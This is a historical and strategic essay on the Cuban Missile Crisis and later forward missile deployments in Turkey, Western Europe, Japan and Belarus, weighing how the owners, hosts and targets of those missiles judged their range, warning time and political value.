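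There is plenty of evidence that the American missiles in Turkey annoyed Khrushchev. One of his aides recalled a conversation by the Black Sea in which Malinovsky pointed towards Turkey and mentioned the missiles there. In mid-May 1962, Khrushchev complained about them publicly while visiting Bulgaria. It is less likely that he sent missiles to Cuba to trade them for the Jupiters. If he had wanted a trade from the start, he would probably have asked for it in his first offer to withdraw, which did not mention Turkey. He added a demand about Turkey on 27 October, along with one about American bases in Pakistan, according to the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 62*. Turkey seems to have mattered more as a precedent, since the Soviet Union had put up with nearby missiles and he expected the United States to do the same.

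Pressure on Berlin is the purpose with the least evidence, although Kennedy worried about the city more than anything else. Garthoff had no doubt that Soviet leaders saw how the missiles might help them in a new confrontation there. The Presidium's agenda for 22 October listed Cuba and Berlin together, but the notes under that heading deal only with Cuba. Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles after the American congressional elections in November. That timing would have suited a new round of pressure on Berlin, but it would have suited the other three purposes equally well.

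Radchenko and Zubok (2023), in *Blundering on the brink*, think Khrushchev acted out of resentment at American assertiveness in Europe and fear that Kennedy would invade Cuba and humiliate Moscow, rather than from cold strategic calculation. They used Communist Party records and documents that the Russian defence ministry declassified in May 2022. A fuller text of their article, which Vandenbroeck reposted with small changes of wording in *When The Past Does Not Go Away*, also cites a fear that China would use the loss of Cuba to challenge Soviet leadership of world communism.

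The defence ministry released more than 30 documents, which the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* describes as mostly about planning and conditions on the island, down to the cigarette ration. They are therefore better evidence of how badly the operation went than of why Khrushchev ordered it. The plan depended on hiding the missiles until they were ready. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, visited Cuba and reported that palm trees would conceal them. In July General Igor Statsenko, whose division was to operate the missiles, flew over the sites and found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground. He and his colleagues told their superiors, but the warning apparently never reached Khrushchev.

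So Khrushchev may have judged fairly well what the missiles would be worth once they were in place, but badly misjudged his chances of getting them there. He did not have to choose among the four purposes, because the same missiles served all of them. His private remarks support the defence of Cuba as a motive, and the number of missiles suggests that he also wanted to narrow the gap.

### How American intelligence misjudged him

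On 19 September, the American intelligence agencies completed SNIE 85-3-62, a special estimate of the Soviet build-up in Cuba. Its conclusions, which the CIA (1992) later published, came close to Khrushchev's own explanation. The agencies thought Moscow mainly wanted to protect Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They recognised that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a "considerable" military advantage. But they thought such a deployment unlikely, because it might provoke the American intervention Moscow was trying to prevent and would not fit Soviet practice. They considered a submarine base more likely.

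The first six R-12s had landed in Cuba ten days earlier.

The agencies said that missiles in Cuba would show a far greater Soviet willingness to take risks than they had seen before, but they wrongly assumed that Khrushchev saw the same risk of intervention that they did. He expected to finish the deployment before the Americans noticed, and he had boasted to Castro's brother Raúl that Kennedy would do nothing. The risk also depended on how Moscow deployed the missiles. According to Garthoff, Bundy and McNamara later agreed that Washington would have found it much harder to object if Moscow had announced them, as the United States had done in Turkey. To judge whether a deployment would be too dangerous for a rival, an analyst therefore has to know how the rival plans to carry it out and what its leader believes about the danger.

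In September the agencies had described Moscow as protecting an ally, but they gave a different account a month later, when they had photographs of the missiles. Teaching American History's *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba* reproduces much of that later estimate, SNIE 11-18-62, dated 19 October. The agencies now thought that a major Soviet aim was to show that the balance of forces had shifted so far that the United States could no longer keep Soviet offensive power out of its own hemisphere. This would work only if others knew about the missiles, so the agencies assumed that Moscow expected the missiles to become public sooner or later.

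The agencies were right that Moscow would not attack the United States from Cuba even if the missiles were ready, but they were less accurate about how firmly it would hold on to them. They doubted that Khrushchev would halt the deployment if Kennedy confronted him. They also thought it unlikely that he meant to bargain the missiles away, because a public withdrawal would damage his relations with Castro. On 23 October the Presidium ordered most of the ships still on their way to turn back, and five days later Khrushchev gave up the missiles, infuriating Castro as the agencies had expected. By then Khrushchev faced a blockade and a possible invasion, a stronger threat than the diplomatic warning the agencies had considered.

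### The warheads Washington missed

The agencies expected Moscow to assure the United States that it tightly controlled the missiles, but neither they nor Kennedy knew how much else Moscow had to control in Cuba. The National Security Archive (2013) used Soviet military reports to establish what had reached the island by late October.

| Weapon | Nuclear warheads | Likely targets |
|---|---|---|
| R-12 medium-range missile | 36 | The United States |
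| R-14 intermediate-range missile | 24, which stayed on their ship | The United States |
| FKR cruise missile, range 111 miles | 80 | The American base at Guantánamo and an invasion force |
| Luna short-range rocket | 12 | An invasion force |
| Il-28 light bomber | 6 bombs | An invasion force |

These add up to Kristensen and Norris's total of 158. Of these, 98 were for the last three types, known as tactical weapons. The cruise missiles were in the plan from the start. Khrushchev added the Lunas and the bombs in September, and turned down a proposal to also send 18 short-range Scud missiles.

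The tactical weapons would add little to Sorensen's count of the megatonnage threatening the United States. The *Aleksandrovsk*, the ship that carried the R-14 warheads, also brought 44 cruise-missile warheads of 14 kilotons each. All 44 together had less explosive force than one of the one-megaton R-14 warheads, and the cruise missiles could barely have reached the tip of Florida. But a single one would have been devastating against troops crowded onto a beach.

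American intelligence found none of the 158 warheads. Analysts assumed that the long-range missiles had their warheads, but when a photograph from 25 October showed a Luna, they discounted the possibility that it had a nuclear warhead too. They mistook the FKRs for a coastal defence missile that carried ordinary explosives. They also underestimated the garrison, putting it at 8,000 to 10,000 men on the day Kennedy announced the blockade, when there were about 42,000. According to the National Security Archive, the Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in an invasion without nuclear weapons.

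Because nobody in Washington knew about the tactical warheads, they could not deter an invasion. They could only make one much worse. In 1992, when McNamara learned about the weapons, he put the probability that the United States would have answered their use with nuclear weapons of its own at "99%", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). If u is the chance that Soviet troops would have used one against an American landing, then

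risk of nuclear war by this route = 0.99 × u

To take two invented values, if u is one in ten, the risk is about 10 per cent, and if u is one in two, it is about 50 per cent. Without the tactical weapons, the risk by this route would have been zero. Under a blockade, only the American troops at Guantánamo would have been within the weapons' range, so the weapons added very little danger. The danger they added therefore depended on Kennedy's decision, and hardly at all on how many missiles the Soviet Union had at home. An adviser could have correctly counted every missile aimed at an American city, concluded that Cuba made no difference to the balance, and recommended an invasion that started a nuclear war.

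Kennedy told General Shoup that using even a tactical nuclear weapon carried a great risk of events "getting out of control so quickly", according to a transcript from the National Security Archive. Shoup raised the possibility of Castro getting hold of such weapons, and said the Soviets claimed to have the keys, just as the Americans had theirs. Kennedy answered that he was sure they did.

### Who could fire them

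The Soviet commander in Cuba was General Issa Pliyev, who had spent nearly his whole career in the cavalry. Statsenko commanded the R-12 and R-14 missiles under him, and Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov was in charge of the warheads, which his men kept apart from the missiles. The depot for the R-12 warheads was between 70 and 300 miles from the three regiments that would have fired them. According to Vandenbroeck's text of the Radchenko and Zubok article, trucks would have taken 14 to 24 hours to bring the warheads to the launchers. The distance made a sudden unauthorised launch less likely, but it also made the missiles less useful for retaliation.

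Historians agree that only Moscow could order an R-12 launch. The National Security Archive believes that the crews also needed codes from Moscow, but *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) found that no nuclear weapon in Cuba had a technical lock. Historians also agree that officers with tactical weapons could physically have fired them without Moscow's help, but they dispute whether these officers ever had permission to do so.

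General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, told a conference in Havana in 1992 that the local commander had authority to use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if he could not reach Moscow. Gribkov produced a draft order to that effect, dated 8 September 1962. Malinovsky never signed it, but Gribkov said that Malinovsky had given the same instruction orally before the commanders left for Cuba, and several of them later said so too. The United States had a very similar policy for some of its own commanders at the time.

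Kramer concludes from the missing signature that Pliyev never had the authority, and Radchenko and Zubok also doubt that he did. Moscow restricted him during the crisis, whatever he had heard in the summer. On 22 October, Khrushchev told the Presidium that Soviet forces might use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing. Malinovsky advised waiting for Kennedy's speech, to avoid giving the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons first. Moscow ordered Pliyev to prepare to fight off an invasion together with the Cubans, but without using Statsenko's missiles or any of Beloborodov's warheads.

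Four days later, Pliyev cabled that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, and he requested authority to prepare the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow refused both. On 27 October Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, which uses the two men's code names, that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. He named the FKRs and Lunas explicitly.

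The National Security Archive thinks this telegram indirectly supports Gribkov, because Moscow would have had less need to forbid something if nobody on the island thought it was allowed. This is weak evidence, since any government expecting an invasion would repeat such an order. Pliyev's request more strongly suggests that he did not think he had the authority, because he would not otherwise have asked for it. But he asked after the order of 22 October, so the request does not show what he believed in September.

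Kramer's strongest point is that the orders were followed. Pliyev asked permission, accepted the refusal, and could not have fired anything without the cooperation of men all along the chain of command. No nuclear weapon went off, and as far as anyone knows nobody tried to use one.

Other orders were less effective. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2, although their instructions allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft. The next day Malinovsky told Pliyev that he had been "too hasty". Also on the 27th, according to Radchenko and Zubok, Statsenko had some R-12 warheads moved towards the most distant regiment, which reduced the time needed to fire from 24 hours to ten. If Kramer is right that Moscow had just refused to let Pliyev do this, either the refusal had not yet reached Statsenko or he ignored it.

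The orders were also never tested in an American attack, the situation that mattered most. Soviet troops under bombardment, possibly out of contact with Moscow, would have had 98 nuclear warheads and a strong reason to use them. The National Security Archive thinks they would almost certainly have fired some at the start of a landing, although the troops never faced that decision. Moscow's own position was not entirely clear either. According to Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 63*, Khrushchev told his colleagues on 28 October that they had issued an order for a retaliatory strike if the Americans attacked. The notes are brief, and it is unclear which weapons he meant.

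### Castro's letter

During the night of 26 October, Castro sent Khrushchev a letter urging him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. Castro later denied proposing this, but Khrushchev had no doubt that he had. In a note dictated on 30 October, Khrushchev asked whether the proposal was temporary madness or a lack of brains.

The letter is less irrational from Castro's position. An invasion would have destroyed his government and killed a great many Cubans, so he already expected most of the losses that a nuclear war would bring to Cuba. Kramer thinks he had also come to believe that the Soviet Union would risk its own destruction for his country. Losing Cuba would have humiliated Khrushchev, but a nuclear war would have destroyed the Soviet Union. The two allies disagreed completely about when the weapons were worth using.

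This made it important that Castro had no say over them. Khrushchev had earlier considered giving Castro command of the Soviet forces in Cuba, including the Lunas and the Il-28s, and keeping only the long-range missiles under Moscow's command, but he decided against it. Castro still had some influence on Pliyev, who commanded the forces, since Pliyev's cable of 26 October apparently mentioned that Castro wanted him to prepare for a nuclear strike.

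### Mikoyan changes his mind

When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles, he did not mention the tactical weapons, and the Americans did not ask about them. Soviet troops had been unloading the *Aleksandrovsk*'s 44 cruise-missile warheads at night that week, while other ships were turning back. In early November Malinovsky told Pliyev to keep the tactical warheads in Cuba, under his command.

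Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to Havana to calm Castro, at first wanted Cuban troops to take over all the remaining Soviet weapons. On 8 November he proposed training them to do so, and the Presidium approved. According to the Miami Herald, Moscow had promised in the summer to give the Cubans control of the tactical warheads. On 13 November, Mikoyan assured Castro that even inspectors on the ground would find the warheads practically impossible to locate.

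In the following days, Castro ordered his gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft. He also told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan concluded that Moscow could not control its ally and should not leave it nuclear weapons. He asked the Presidium for permission to say that an "unpublished law", which he had most likely made up, prevented the Soviet Union from giving such weapons to another country.

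On 22 November, in a meeting of more than four hours, Castro begged Mikoyan to leave the warheads, pointing out that the Americans did not know about them and that the Cubans could hide them in caves. Mikoyan refused. The decision may not have been his originally, because Malinovsky had ordered the warheads home in a telegram dated 20 November. The National Security Archive suspects that the date is wrong, or that the ministry was anticipating the politicians' decision.

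Kennedy ended the quarantine on 20 November, while all 98 tactical warheads were still in Cuba. Soviet troops began taking them to the port of Mariel five days later. On 1 December the cargo ship *Arkhangelsk* carried them away without American intelligence realising what was on board.

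## How owners and targets judged missiles in Turkey, Europe, Japan and Belarus

When the last Soviet nuclear warheads left Cuba in December 1962, 15 American Jupiter missiles were still near Izmir in Turkey. Kennedy had secretly promised Khrushchev that the United States would remove them. American officials thought little of the Jupiters, the Turkish government was proud of them, and Khrushchev compared them to his own missiles in Cuba. Governments have since disagreed in similar ways about missiles in Western Europe, Japan and Belarus. In each case, the claims of the owner and the target can be checked against the missiles' range and flight time.

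A rough formula is enough for the flight times. A ballistic missile on its most efficient path to a target at distance R coasts for about

t = √(2R/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. (This treats the earth as flat, which makes little difference at these ranges.) Western Cuba is about 1,900 kilometres from Washington, which gives a little over ten minutes. Norris put the whole flight at 13, so the powered part adds about three minutes.

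### The Jupiters in Turkey

Turkey agreed to take the missiles in October 1959, after France and others had declined. NATO's supreme commander could launch them only with the consent of both the American and Turkish governments. Seydi's *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) describes them as obsolescent because they burned liquid fuel and were slow to ignite, inaccurate and easy to destroy.

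Izmir is about 2,100 kilometres from Moscow, within the Jupiter's range of roughly 2,400, and a missile launched there would have reached Moscow in about 14 minutes. Soviet missiles in Cuba needed almost the same time to reach Washington. Khrushchev's comparison was therefore fair on flight time but not on numbers. The fifteen Jupiters made up less than 0.5 per cent of the roughly 3,500 weapons the United States had ready at the peak of the crisis, whereas the R-12s in Cuba increased the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States by more than half.

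Kennedy's advisers spent much of 27 October discussing the Jupiters. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) is a shortened version of McGeorge Bundy's transcript of the secret recordings. Nobody in the published version defends the missiles' military value. Kennedy told the group that the United States had tried the year before to get the missiles out of Turkey because they were "not militarily useful". George Ball called them obsolete and said giving them up would not reduce NATO's power to retaliate.

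McNamara thought the Jupiters would be worse than useless if the United States attacked Cuba, because their main effect would be to give Moscow a target. If they were still in place, he expected the Soviet Union to attack them. NATO would then have to respond, at the very least with conventional attacks on Soviet warships or naval bases in the Black Sea, and he called such an exchange "damned dangerous". He wanted to disable the Jupiters before any attack on Cuba and tell the world that Polaris submarines now covered the same targets.

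Ball answered that Moscow would hit something else, such as Berlin, and that the United States would have given up its missiles for nothing. Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why, if McNamara was willing to lose the Jupiters anyway, the United States shouldn't trade them for the missiles in Cuba.

Kennedy had been leaning toward the trade since morning. He thought most people would consider Khrushchev's offer fair, and that a war over Cuba would look very bad if people later learned that the United States could have avoided it by removing missiles it did not want. Some allies were telling him to refuse the trade, but he expected them to change their minds once the Soviets had seized Berlin.

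The alliance stood in the way of a trade. Bundy told Kennedy that everyone in the government who dealt with the allies expected serious trouble if Washington seemed to be trading away Turkey's defence to protect itself. "It's irrational, and it's crazy, but it's a terribly powerful fact," he said. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, feared that a trade would call the whole network of American bases into question. Llewellyn Thompson, the adviser on Soviet affairs, had a different objection, that exchanging missile for missile and technician for technician would leave Soviet aircraft and personnel in Cuba.

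Ball changed his position during the day. In the morning he warned that merely raising the subject with the Turks would be extremely unsettling. By the evening, with an American pilot dead and an attack on Cuba perhaps days away, he was ready to trade the Jupiters, and said that if this was enough to wreck NATO, then NATO wasn't much good to the United States. The missiles were no less useful than before, but the risk of keeping them had grown.

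### The view from Ankara

Raymond Hare, the American ambassador to Turkey, wrote in the State Department's *Telegram 587 from Ankara, October 26* that he himself had "no brief to make for Jupiters". But the Turks had refused an American suggestion in 1961 to cancel the project, and they deeply resented any comparison with Cuba. He expected them to demand a sizeable quantity of other weapons if the missiles were removed. Garthoff likewise wrote, in the paper that Kitchen forwarded to Nitze on 27 October, that the Jupiters had always been to the Turks "a proud symbol of their ability to strike back if they are hit".

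Hare also suggested that the Soviets might overvalue the missiles because "propinquity tends to magnify". He was referring to Moscow's reaction to military installations on its borders, whatever their purpose. This would make the Jupiters useful to trade, since the Soviets would give up more for them than they were worth. He added that an asset near the end of its life has to be traded before the other side notices its age.

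His idea is plausible, but Soviet behaviour that week is only weak evidence for it. Khrushchev asked for the removal of the Jupiters only in his second offer. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and offered to end the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) records that Dobrynin himself asked about Turkey. Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if Turkey was the only obstacle, but needed four or five months and could say nothing about it in public. Kennedy confirmed the understanding three days later, according to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962).

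A secret concession had much less propaganda value for Khrushchev than a public one. He accepted it anyway, which suggests that he wanted the missiles in Turkey gone. But his acceptance does not show how much he would have given up to get them removed, because by then he was also trying to avoid an American attack on Cuba.

### Submarines instead

According to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, only nine American officials knew about the deal. The rest of the government had to use military arguments to persuade Turkey and Italy, which also had Jupiters, to give up the missiles. At a NATO meeting in Paris that December, McNamara proposed dismantling all the Jupiters by 1 April and stationing Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean. He also offered both governments a part in choosing the submarines' targets, according to the State Department's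 *Telegram from the Department of State to the Embassy in Turkey* (1962). American officials agreed among themselves to speak of replacing the Jupiters and to avoid the word "withdrawal".

Three submarines with 16 missiles each would replace 15 Jupiters in Turkey and 30 in Italy, so the number of missiles would barely change, from 45 to 48. The submarines were far more likely than the Jupiters to survive a Soviet attack.

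General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, rejected this arithmetic. A Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum in the Wilson Center archive records his view that the allies would see a subtraction from their total strength and "merely a redistribution of the remaining force". The United States already had the submarines or was building them, and would have sent them to sea whether or not it removed the Jupiters. Removing the Jupiters therefore left NATO with 45 fewer missiles than it would otherwise have had. The Joint Chiefs told American commanders that the loss was small beside a planned increase from 350 to about 800 American long-range missiles. But that increase was also planned regardless of the Jupiters, so Norstad's objection applies to it too.

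Both sides could be right because they were judging different uses of the missiles. Removing the Jupiters would leave NATO with 45 fewer missiles for a first strike, but it would barely reduce NATO's ability to retaliate after a Soviet attack, because hardly any Jupiters would have survived.

The allies' reactions are a fairly good test of commitment theory, because the allies were losing a visible missile and getting a better one, the submarine-launched Polaris, that they could not see. İlhami Sancar, the Turkish defence minister, told McNamara that the change would leave Turkey in a condition of "aloneness". His Italian counterpart, Giulio Andreotti, called it a "graphic step backward" for Italy's part in nuclear defence. Neither seems to have argued that Polaris was a worse missile. Burr and Nuti found that Turkey wanted full Turkish crews on the submarines, which Washington refused.

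But objecting also got Turkey earlier delivery of F-104G fighter-bombers, and Washington made the timing depend on progress in the talks. Sancar raised the late delivery of the aircraft in the same meeting where he spoke of aloneness. It's impossible to say how much of his distress was about the alliance and how much about the aircraft, and he may not have separated the two himself.

The damage that Bundy had feared did not appear. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, talked to Italian leaders in January 1963 and reported that almost everyone suspected a bargain with Moscow, but Italy's Council of Ministers approved the removal unanimously. The Air Force dismantled the missiles in April under the code names Pot Pie I and II, with orders to leave them "unidentifiable", according to the National Security Archive. A Polaris submarine then visited Izmir, prompting the headline "Submarine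 Which Scares Soviets Is In Izmir". *Pot Pie Withdrawal*, a history of the operation, concludes that the removal caused no serious rift with Turkey. The advisers may still have been right about an openly announced trade, which nobody tried. But they seem to have overestimated how much losing the Jupiters would matter to the alliance if Washington sent a visible replacement.

### The Euromissiles

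In 1976 the Soviet Union began to replace its R-12s and R-14s, the types it had sent to Cuba, with a missile NATO called the SS-20. It carried three warheads about 5,000 kilometres and could hit any capital in Western Europe from deep inside Soviet territory. Moscow described this as modernisation, which was partly true, since the old missiles could already destroy Western Europe. But they were slow to fire and easy to find, while the SS-20 was mobile and could survive a first strike.

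Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, explained why this worried him in a lecture in London in October 1977. He argued that superpower agreements were making the two sides' long-range nuclear forces cancel out, so any Soviet advantage within Europe mattered more than before. His argument was about bargaining position and American guarantees, so he could have been alarmed by the SS-20 even if he accepted that it added little to the number of West Germans the Soviet Union could kill.

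In December 1979, NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in five European countries, while offering Moscow talks on limiting such missiles. American submarines already had about 400 warheads assigned to NATO's commander. In 1963 Washington had told Turkey and Italy that submarines were better than land-based missiles, and militarily they still were. European governments now wanted missiles on their own soil because a Soviet attack on Western Europe would threaten to overrun the missiles, making it harder for Washington to stay out of the war. NATO's public case relied heavily on the Soviet SS-20 missile, but many of its officials thought the alliance needed its own missiles in Europe for this reason, regardless of how many SS-20s there were.

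Soviet leaders paid most attention to the Pershing II. They said they feared it would be used to destroy a few bunkers from which they would have ordered retaliation. It was well suited to this, because a radar in its nose made it very accurate and it could fly its full range of about 1,800 kilometres in about 13 minutes, while an ICBM from the United States took half an hour. There were too few Pershing IIs to disarm the Soviet Union. Each carried one warhead, so even if all 108 had hit their targets, they would have destroyed less than 8 per cent of some 1,400 Soviet ICBM launchers.

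The bases in south-western Germany were about 2,000 kilometres from Moscow, so by American figures the missile would have fallen some 200 kilometres short. Soviet publications gave its range as 2,500 kilometres. The higher figure helped the Soviet campaign against the deployment, but a cautious Soviet planner might also have assumed it in good faith. The missile's value in a first strike depended on its range, and nobody in Moscow could be sure that the Americans were giving the true figure or that they would not extend the range later.

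Accounts still differ on how frightened Soviet leaders were. From 1981, Soviet intelligence ran an operation called RYAN to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board criticised that conclusion and warned that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger without knowing it. The historian Simon Miles has since argued from Eastern bloc archives that there was no serious scare.

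The first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany about two weeks after the exercise ended, so even if the scare was real, they could have added to it only because Moscow expected them. Soviet actions over a longer period are somewhat better evidence of concern about command centres. In 1985 Moscow brought into service a system, usually known as Perimeter, meant to get launch orders through even if an attack had killed the leadership. But work on it had begun in the 1970s, before NATO chose the Pershing II, so the missile was at most one reason for it.

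Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, eliminating all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Besides removing the American missiles, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end an expensive competition and improve relations with the West, and the Soviet Union kept thousands of other warheads that could reach Western Europe. The roughly two-to-one ratio therefore doesn't show that Moscow thought one American missile in Germany was worth two of its own. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander, objected to giving up the American missiles even in return for the SS-20s, much as Norstad had objected to losing the Jupiters.

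### Typhon launchers in the Philippines and Japan

The INF Treaty did not cover missiles on ships. After the United States left the treaty in August 2019, the US Army put two types of Navy missile, the Tomahawk cruise missile and the SM-6, into a launcher on a trailer and called the system Typhon. The Army first deployed the launcher abroad in April 2024, to the northern Philippines. In September 2025 it showed a Typhon in Japan during an exercise with more than 19,000 American and Japanese troops. It brought the system back to Japan in 2026, this time to Kanoya on the southern island of Kyushu.

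The United States justifies placing Typhon missiles in Japan as deterrence. Chavez (2025) reports in *China bristles at US Army’s Typhon missile launcher in Japan* that the Army had sent a second battery to Hawaii, apparently to move it around the region after several Asian governments asked for it. As with the Pershing II, the demand came partly from host governments.

China's foreign ministry said in 2025 that the Typhon launcher posed a "substantial threat to regional strategic security" and called for its immediate withdrawal. Russia's foreign ministry called it a direct strategic threat and promised "military-technical measures". Russia protested again in a note to Japan on 3 September 2026, and China confirmed later that month that it had sent one too, according to *Japan’s deployment of Typhon missile system another example of Japan’s accelerated remilitarization* (2026), a report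 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese spokesman described Typhon as a "strategic offensive weapon".

The distances partly support the complaint. Kanoya is about 900 kilometres from Shanghai, 1,300 from Vladivostok and 1,600 from Beijing, and the last figure is close to the usual estimate of the Tomahawk's range. However, a Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner. It would take an hour to reach Shanghai and nearly two to reach Beijing, so it is poorly suited to a surprise attack on a government before leaders can give orders. Current Tomahawks also carry conventional warheads.

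An American destroyer in the East China Sea can fire the same missile from closer in. It has at least 90 launch cells, though it needs many of them for air defence, while a Typhon battery has 16 missiles on four launchers. One battery therefore adds less firepower to a first salvo than one more ship could. But the Army can reload a battery from a truck, whereas a destroyer normally has to go back to port. Batteries on land also let ships carry fewer Tomahawks and more of other weapons, and a launcher on a road is hard to find. These advantages would grow if the Army sent many batteries. Beijing could reasonably worry about that, just as Kennedy's advisers worried about the next 50 missiles in Cuba.

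The main difference is political. Japan had to agree to a launcher at Kanoya, and China could not destroy it without attacking Japanese territory, whereas a ship can leave without anybody's permission. Beijing may mind Japan's involvement most. In its 2026 statement, which was largely about Japan, it accused the country of remilitarising, told it to reflect on its history of aggression and mentioned the anniversary of the Tokyo war crimes trials. The protests as reported mention no ranges, numbers or targets, so they are better evidence that China wants to make it harder for Japan to host American missiles than of what Chinese officers think a battery can do.

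In July 2024, Washington and Berlin announced that American units with Tomahawks, SM-6s and a hypersonic missile still in development would begin rotating through Germany in 2026. The two governments stressed that these weapons had a much longer range than existing land-based ones in Europe. This comparison made the deployment look more useful because it left out the Tomahawks on American ships and submarines. Vladimir Putin made the deployment look more dangerous by saying that such missiles could reach targets in Russia in about ten minutes, which is possible only for the hypersonic one. In July 2025, Germany also asked to buy its own Typhon launchers.

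### Oreshnik in Belarus

Russia's Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, would also have violated the INF Treaty. It can carry up to six nuclear warheads or inert metal darts. Russia fired one at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. In December 2025 the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, announced that the first Oreshniks had arrived in his country, but he would not say where they were.

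Researchers at Middlebury College worked out where the Oreshnik missile would be based in Belarus from Lukashenko's hints and satellite images (Lewis 2025, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*). Lukashenko had said that he wanted a site near the Russian region of Smolensk and that builders had prepared it unusually fast. The team found a disused airfield called Krichev-6, where crews suddenly cleared a small lumber mill in August 2025 and began to build. The crews also rebuilt the railhead in the style of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces. Lewis's team took this as the main sign that the site was meant for a nuclear-capable missile under those forces' control.

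Krichev-6 is five kilometres from the Russian border.

Lewis estimates the missile's range at around 3,500 kilometres with several warheads. The site in Belarus extends its reach by at most five kilometres, or about 0.14 per cent, compared with a launcher just across the border in Russia. Berlin is about 1,220 kilometres from Krichev, and by the formula above, the extra five kilometres would lengthen the flight by one second. Uncertainty about the missile's range matters far more. The US government says that Russia developed the Oreshnik from the RS-26, which it tested with a full payload to just over 2,000 kilometres. That is about 1,500 kilometres less than Lewis's estimate, a difference 300 times the distance from the airfield to the border.

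The answer is larger if the baseline is Kapustin Yar, the test range from which Russia fired the Oreshnik at Dnipro. Kapustin Yar is about 1,100 kilometres south-east of Krichev.

| Launch site | Distance to Berlin | Flight time to Berlin | Distance to London | Distance to Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapustin Yar, Russia | 2,300 km | 14 minutes | 3,200 km | 3,900 km |
| Russia, just across the border from Krichev | 1,225 km | 11 minutes | 2,150 km | 3,000 km |
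| Krichev-6, Belarus | 1,220 km | 11 minutes | 2,140 km | 3,000 km |
| Brest, on Belarus's western border | 700 km | 9 minutes | 1,600 km | 2,500 km |

Deploying the missiles in Belarus shortens Europe's warning compared with launching them from Kapustin Yar. Berlin loses about three minutes of warning, and Madrid comes within range. But Russia could have gained all of this by placing the missiles on its own soil, five kilometres from the Belarusian border. It could have gained more by placing them in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, which is only a little over 500 kilometres from Berlin.

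The choice of site also suggests that warning time was not the main consideration. A base at Brest would have cut the flight time to Berlin by another two minutes. But Russian experts quoted by Lewis's team advised against going far west, because Western air defences might intercept the missiles as they climbed. They preferred the Mogilev region, which includes Krichev and is barely forward of Russia, for its forests, its railways and its distance from American ATACMS missiles.

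The most likely reason for placing the Oreshnik in Belarus is therefore political. Lukashenko said only that the missile stood "where it is more advantageous", but he can say that his country hosts it, which ties Belarus's defence more closely to Russia's. Belarus already had Russian nuclear weapons for its attack aircraft and short-range Iskander missiles, so even as a symbol the Oreshnik added less than the publicity implied.

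### Whether targets rate missiles more highly than owners

These cases give Hare's remark about propinquity some support, though less than the public record suggests. The target usually sounded more worried than the owner. But a target has good reason to sound worried, since complaining is easy and may persuade the host to reconsider. Historians also write about the deployments that caused arguments, so the comparison leaves out those that no target minded.

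Private records are scarcer and more mixed. Soviet leaders probably did fear what a very accurate missile could do to their command centres, although they may have exaggerated its range. By contrast, Khrushchev expected more from his own missiles in Cuba than McNamara did, although the US Joint Chiefs were closer to Khrushchev's view. An army that has to defend against a missile tends to rate it more highly than a politician who assumes nobody will use it.

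When a target rates a forward missile more highly than its owner does, both may be reasoning sensibly from what they know. The owner compares the missile with the other weapons it could use against the same target and finds that the missile adds little. The target does not know exactly how far the missile can fly, how many more will follow or what the owner intends, so it has to prepare for unfavourable answers.

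Host countries often rated deployments more highly than owners or targets did. Turkey resisted losing missiles that the Americans thought obsolete, and West Germany's chancellor gave the warning that led to the Pershing II deployment. Hosts mainly cared whether the owner would fight for them, so their judgements are little evidence of the missiles' range or accuracy.

Public statements deserve the most suspicion when the speaker wants something from the listener. The clearest example is the American government's denial of a deal over the Jupiter missiles. McNamara and Rusk told Congress that there had been no deal, and Kennedy and McNamara told the Italian prime minister the same. Bundy knew about the deal when he published his transcripts in 1987, but the commentary printed with them said Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin only that the missiles would probably be removed in due course. According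 to Burr and Nuti, the surviving officials did not fully acknowledge the deal until Dobrynin disclosed it in 1989.

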